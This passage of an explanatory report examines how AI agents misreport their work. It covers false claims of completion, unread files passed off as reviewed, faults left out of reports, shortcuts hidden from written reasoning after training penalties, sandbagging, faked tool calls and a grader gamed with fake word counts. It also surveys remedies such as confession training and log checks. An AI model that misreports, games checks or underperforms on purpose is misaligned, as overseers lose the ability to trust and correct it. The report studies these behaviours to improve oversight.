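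Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems to test how much it helps the models. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had seen the score. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the hidden score. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its training data, and they were often poor predictors of the real score.

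Even with the score, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a gain was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Reruns can reveal that a result was lucky if a researcher looks at all of them, but keeping only the best run, as in the Epoch AI study, can itself produce a lucky result.

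### Predicting an experiment's result

In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that models and people had proposed. Each model saw a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same attempt. The researchers divided the size of each error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in that attempt, so an error of 1 equals that average change.

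Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting that it would equal the best score so far gave 0.56. Random variation makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. Models have an error of about 0.41, roughly halfway between 0.61 and 0.21. Their predictions are clearly better than the simple rules but too inaccurate to replace most experiments. They would be most useful for ruling out ideas that are likely to make the score much worse.

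This measures a skill that an agent needs when deciding which experiments to skip in an improvement loop. It is not quite a test of self-assessment, because the models were often predicting the results of someone else's experiments and did not state how sure they were.

Making predictions might also help a model choose better experiments. When researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. The model also searched the literature much more widely, so the predictions may not have caused any gain.

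### Underrating general ability

Models often overestimate how well they will do on a single task, but in Variengien's short experiment, recent models tended to underestimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Without a system prompt, which normally tells them which model they are, they could name their family, such as Claude, but not their size or version.

The models' estimates changed little after they tested themselves. Most of the change happened because they worked out how recent their training data was and concluded that they must be newer than they had thought. Variengien suggests that models judge themselves mainly by descriptions of older models in their training text, rather than by the very hard tasks they solved during reinforcement learning.

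This is compatible with the overconfidence found on coding tasks, because a general index compares a model with other models, whereas a forecast is about one task, often from a benchmark designed to be hard for current models. A model whose estimates barely change could make both errors. If it always rates itself about as capable as last year's models, it will underrate itself after every upgrade. If its forecasts also stay about the same whatever the task, they will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, as Claude Opus 5's self-scores were when it rebuilt programs.

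Models may also fail to use their general self-estimate when they forecast their results on specific tasks. Suppose a model rates itself as capable as an older model that solves 30% of a set of coding tasks. Forecasts based on that rating should average about 30%. If they average 75%, either the model isn't using the rating or it would also forecast 75% for the older model. Researchers could find out which by asking it to forecast the older model's results on the same tasks. If its forecasts average 30% for the older model and 75% for itself, it has useful information about the tasks' difficulty that it doesn't apply to its own chances.

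## Whether self-reports hide weaknesses from overseers

Overseers often see only an agent's report of its work, so they can miss a weakness even when the agent had information about it. Suppose a coding agent repairs a login service, but its patch breaks password resets. The agent may never have tried a reset, in which case it doesn't know about the fault. It may have seen a reset fail and left this out of its report. Or it may have seen resets fail and claimed that they work, to get the patch accepted.

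An agent could report "The login service is fixed" because it does not know about a remaining fault, because it leaves out a fault it knows about, or because it is misreporting on purpose. These cases call for different remedies. An agent that does not know about a fault needs better tests, while one that leaves faults out may only need a direct question or a different reward. If an agent misreports on purpose, its answers to further questions are suspect too.

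### Telling ignorance from silence

The agent's log is the easiest evidence to check. If the log contains no reset, the agent had not observed the fault, so it had nothing to report. If it contains a failed reset, the agent had the information but may have overlooked it, as models often do with errors in their own text.

Asking the agent directly can help show whether it knew about a failure. If it correctly answers "Did any reset fail?" without looking at anything new, it could have reported the failure unprompted. But the question also hints that something may have gone wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that announced it had fixed a problem with missing database tables. When the user got the same errors again, the agent re-read its code and found that the code discarded every database command.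 The admission came from a new inspection, so it does not show that the agent knew about the fault when it wrote the report.

Showing that an agent misreports on purpose is harder. Researchers could repeat a task and change only what happens after the agent admits a fault. If the agent admits faults when doing so has no consequences, but not when it would get the patch rejected, ignorance cannot explain the difference. The agent might still be following a habit that training happened to reward, rather than planning to deceive.

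*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activation patterns linked to concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. These patterns suggest that the model internally represented what it was doing. They are weaker evidence that it aimed to deceive, since a model might represent concealment simply because the situation involves it.

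### Claims of finished work

Most measurements so far address the simpler question of whether agents did the work they reported. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

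The agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose gaps.

If an agent doesn't admit to skipping a file, that is therefore only weak evidence that it read them all. Before reading any report, an overseer could assume a 68% chance that the agent had skipped a file. If agents that read every file never wrongly said they had skipped one, a report with no admission would lower that chance only to 63%.

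The false claims also hid defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their overseers would know to look again. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to all agent work.

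The agents' tool records showed which files they had opened, so missing information cannot explain most of these claims. It may explain more of them when an agent delegates the reading to helper agents and relies on their summaries. In a separate experiment, agents that were required to delegate covered more files. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that was misleading rose for Claude models and stayed near 100% for GPT models.

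False claims are also common in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

Many of the overstated reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the healthy version was the old one. These agents had real evidence but didn't check that it applied to their claims, which looks more like ignorance than concealment.

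*AgentSWE* (2026) is closer to an improvement loop because it has coding agents build and improve other agents. It compared the builders' final reports with the logs and found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output, but it had never run that version. Qwen3.6 reported that all the citations from its web-research agent worked and did not mention that a grader had told it one round earlier that none matched.

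By contrast, none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. This small sample is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13%, but these reports still seem much more reliable than claims of success.

### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding, and Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its cards for the Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on helper agents' claims without verifying them.

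Models have improved sharply on some of the companies' own measurements. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), the model wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth's experiment, Fable 5 misled in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The difference may depend on what the agent has to notice. Anthropic's tests use records that contain failures, such as a test that did not pass. An unread file produces no error message, so to notice one, the agent has to compare what it did with what it was asked to do.

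Training a model to admit one kind of failure may also not make it admit another. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed an earlier model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were given reviews that were tedious but possible, and they still misled in 94% of the ones they didn't complete.

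Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Better self-knowledge would not have helped the user in those cases, because the model was already unsure but its answer did not show it.

### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Developers can make such omissions more common by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, or ways to get a good grade without doing the task as intended. The penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

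Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts, although the total had risen.

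In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

Training could teach a model not to mention its shortcuts even if the model never intended to deceive anyone. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time, and a shortcut earns full reward unless the grader notices it. If the grader notices 80% of the shortcuts the model mentions and 30% of those it doesn't, a mentioned shortcut earns the reward 20% of the time and an unmentioned one 70%. Training would therefore favour unmentioned shortcuts over both mentioned ones and honest attempts.

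Training on self-assessments carries the same risk if admitting a weakness lowers the model's reward. The Brier reward avoids this when an external check determines whether the model succeeded. But if an improvement loop sends low-confidence work back and gives it a lower grade, the model can raise its grade by stating higher confidence without doing better work. Even without a penalty, a loop that keeps whichever version of an agent reports the fewest problems may select the one that omits the most problems from its reports.

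Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Models can become harder to monitor for other reasons too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra's monitorability, or how well monitors can detect what a model is doing, had decreased, which would make the drop in flags weaker evidence of better behaviour.

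### Confessions that cannot lower the grade

If penalties discourage admissions, one remedy is to stop penalizing them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote its ordinary answer and then a separate confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions the answer should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. One grader scored the answer, and another scored only the honesty and completeness of the confession. The confession did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated and admitted it kept the reward for cheating and received another for admitting it.

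Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty should earn more reward in the confession even if it doesn't in the answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the cheating might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can instead point to the exact lines of code where it cheated, which the grader can easily verify. If the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

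In one experiment, OpenAI asked a model in training to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that counted badly graded the letters, and the model in training learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. The grader became worse at detecting failures as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions about whether it had followed the instructions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures, including ones the grader had missed.

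Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed more than a fifth of its violations.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a failed objective rather than uncertainty about whether the behaviour had occurred. The model may therefore have had some of this information before training, much as RLCR seems to have worked partly by teaching models to report confidence they already had.

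### Errors that no confession contains

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. Confession training can do little about undetected mistakes. If a model wrongly judges that its patch works, an honest confession will state that the model followed the instructions. The grader has no answer key, so it may also find the patch plausible and reward the confession. Kaddour's reviewer predicted that a broken browser patch would work, so even an honest report from it would have misled an overseer.

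The reward can also fail to bring out subtle faults that the model knows about. Suppose the grader discovers an omitted fault 1% of the time, but misunderstands a complicated admission and marks it as wrong 5% of the time. If the penalties are equal, the model does better by omitting the fault and confessing to something minor. Making the penalty for a discovered omission more than five times as large would reverse this, but developers would need some idea of how often their grader misses omitted faults.

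Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession follows a fixed structure, so it may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a model's written reasoning might. In their first comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions are not designed to reveal.

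OpenAI's method trains the same parameters that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could affect that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a small add-on to report honestly and switches it off while the main model answers. Training the add-on therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, but the add-on cannot report a fact that the main model never encoded.

### Deliberately low scores

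Tests have found that models can sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability on a test. In one such test, Barak and colleagues' model seemed to confess less fully after training than before. Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that they were deliberate. An overseer could easily mistake such a confession for a report of honest errors.

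A low self-estimate does not prove low ability, even when it matches the model's score. Suppose a model could solve 80% of a set of tasks but deliberately solves only 30% and gives an average forecast of 30%. An external check of the answers would confirm both the score and the forecast, but it would show only that the model can solve at least 30% of the tasks.

Models can underrate themselves without sandbagging, so a low self-estimate is not evidence of it. GPT-5, for example, reported not knowing financial facts that it could pick out of a list. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging, but that is reassuring only if the monitoring could have detected it.

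Accurate self-knowledge would also help a misused or misaligned system, because it could avoid actions that were likely to fail.

### Reports and outside measurement

Self-reports take little effort to collect and can cover things that no test measures. For example, the robot agent described earlier reported several faults in the system around it that people later fixed. Reports like these can save people from having to search for faults, and they can be useful even if some are wrong, as long as they are easy to check.

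False reports cause problems later. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. These averages cover only claims that users caught. A false claim that nobody challenges can carry over into the next task or, in an improvement loop, into the next version of the system.

Checking a report against the agent's log can prevent some of this. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the log, guided by their list of common misreports. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The paper's figures imply that about 21% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with only 3% of those that the guided check did not flag.

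This check works well against omissions and exaggerations because the evidence is already in the log. Only a test of the finished work can find a fault that none of the agent's actions revealed, such as a broken password reset that nobody tried. The log also has to come from a system the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a hacking incident in which at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

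Outside measurement should therefore decide whether work is accepted, but overseers lose useful information if they ignore what agents admit. They also need to test some of the work in which agents report no faults. If they investigate only admissions, an agent can avoid scrutiny by staying silent, and they will never learn how much its reports leave out. For example, if an agent reports no faults in 1,000 pieces of work, and overseers test a random 100 and find faults in 30, they can estimate that about 300 of the 1,000 are faulty, even if the agent did not know about any of those faults.
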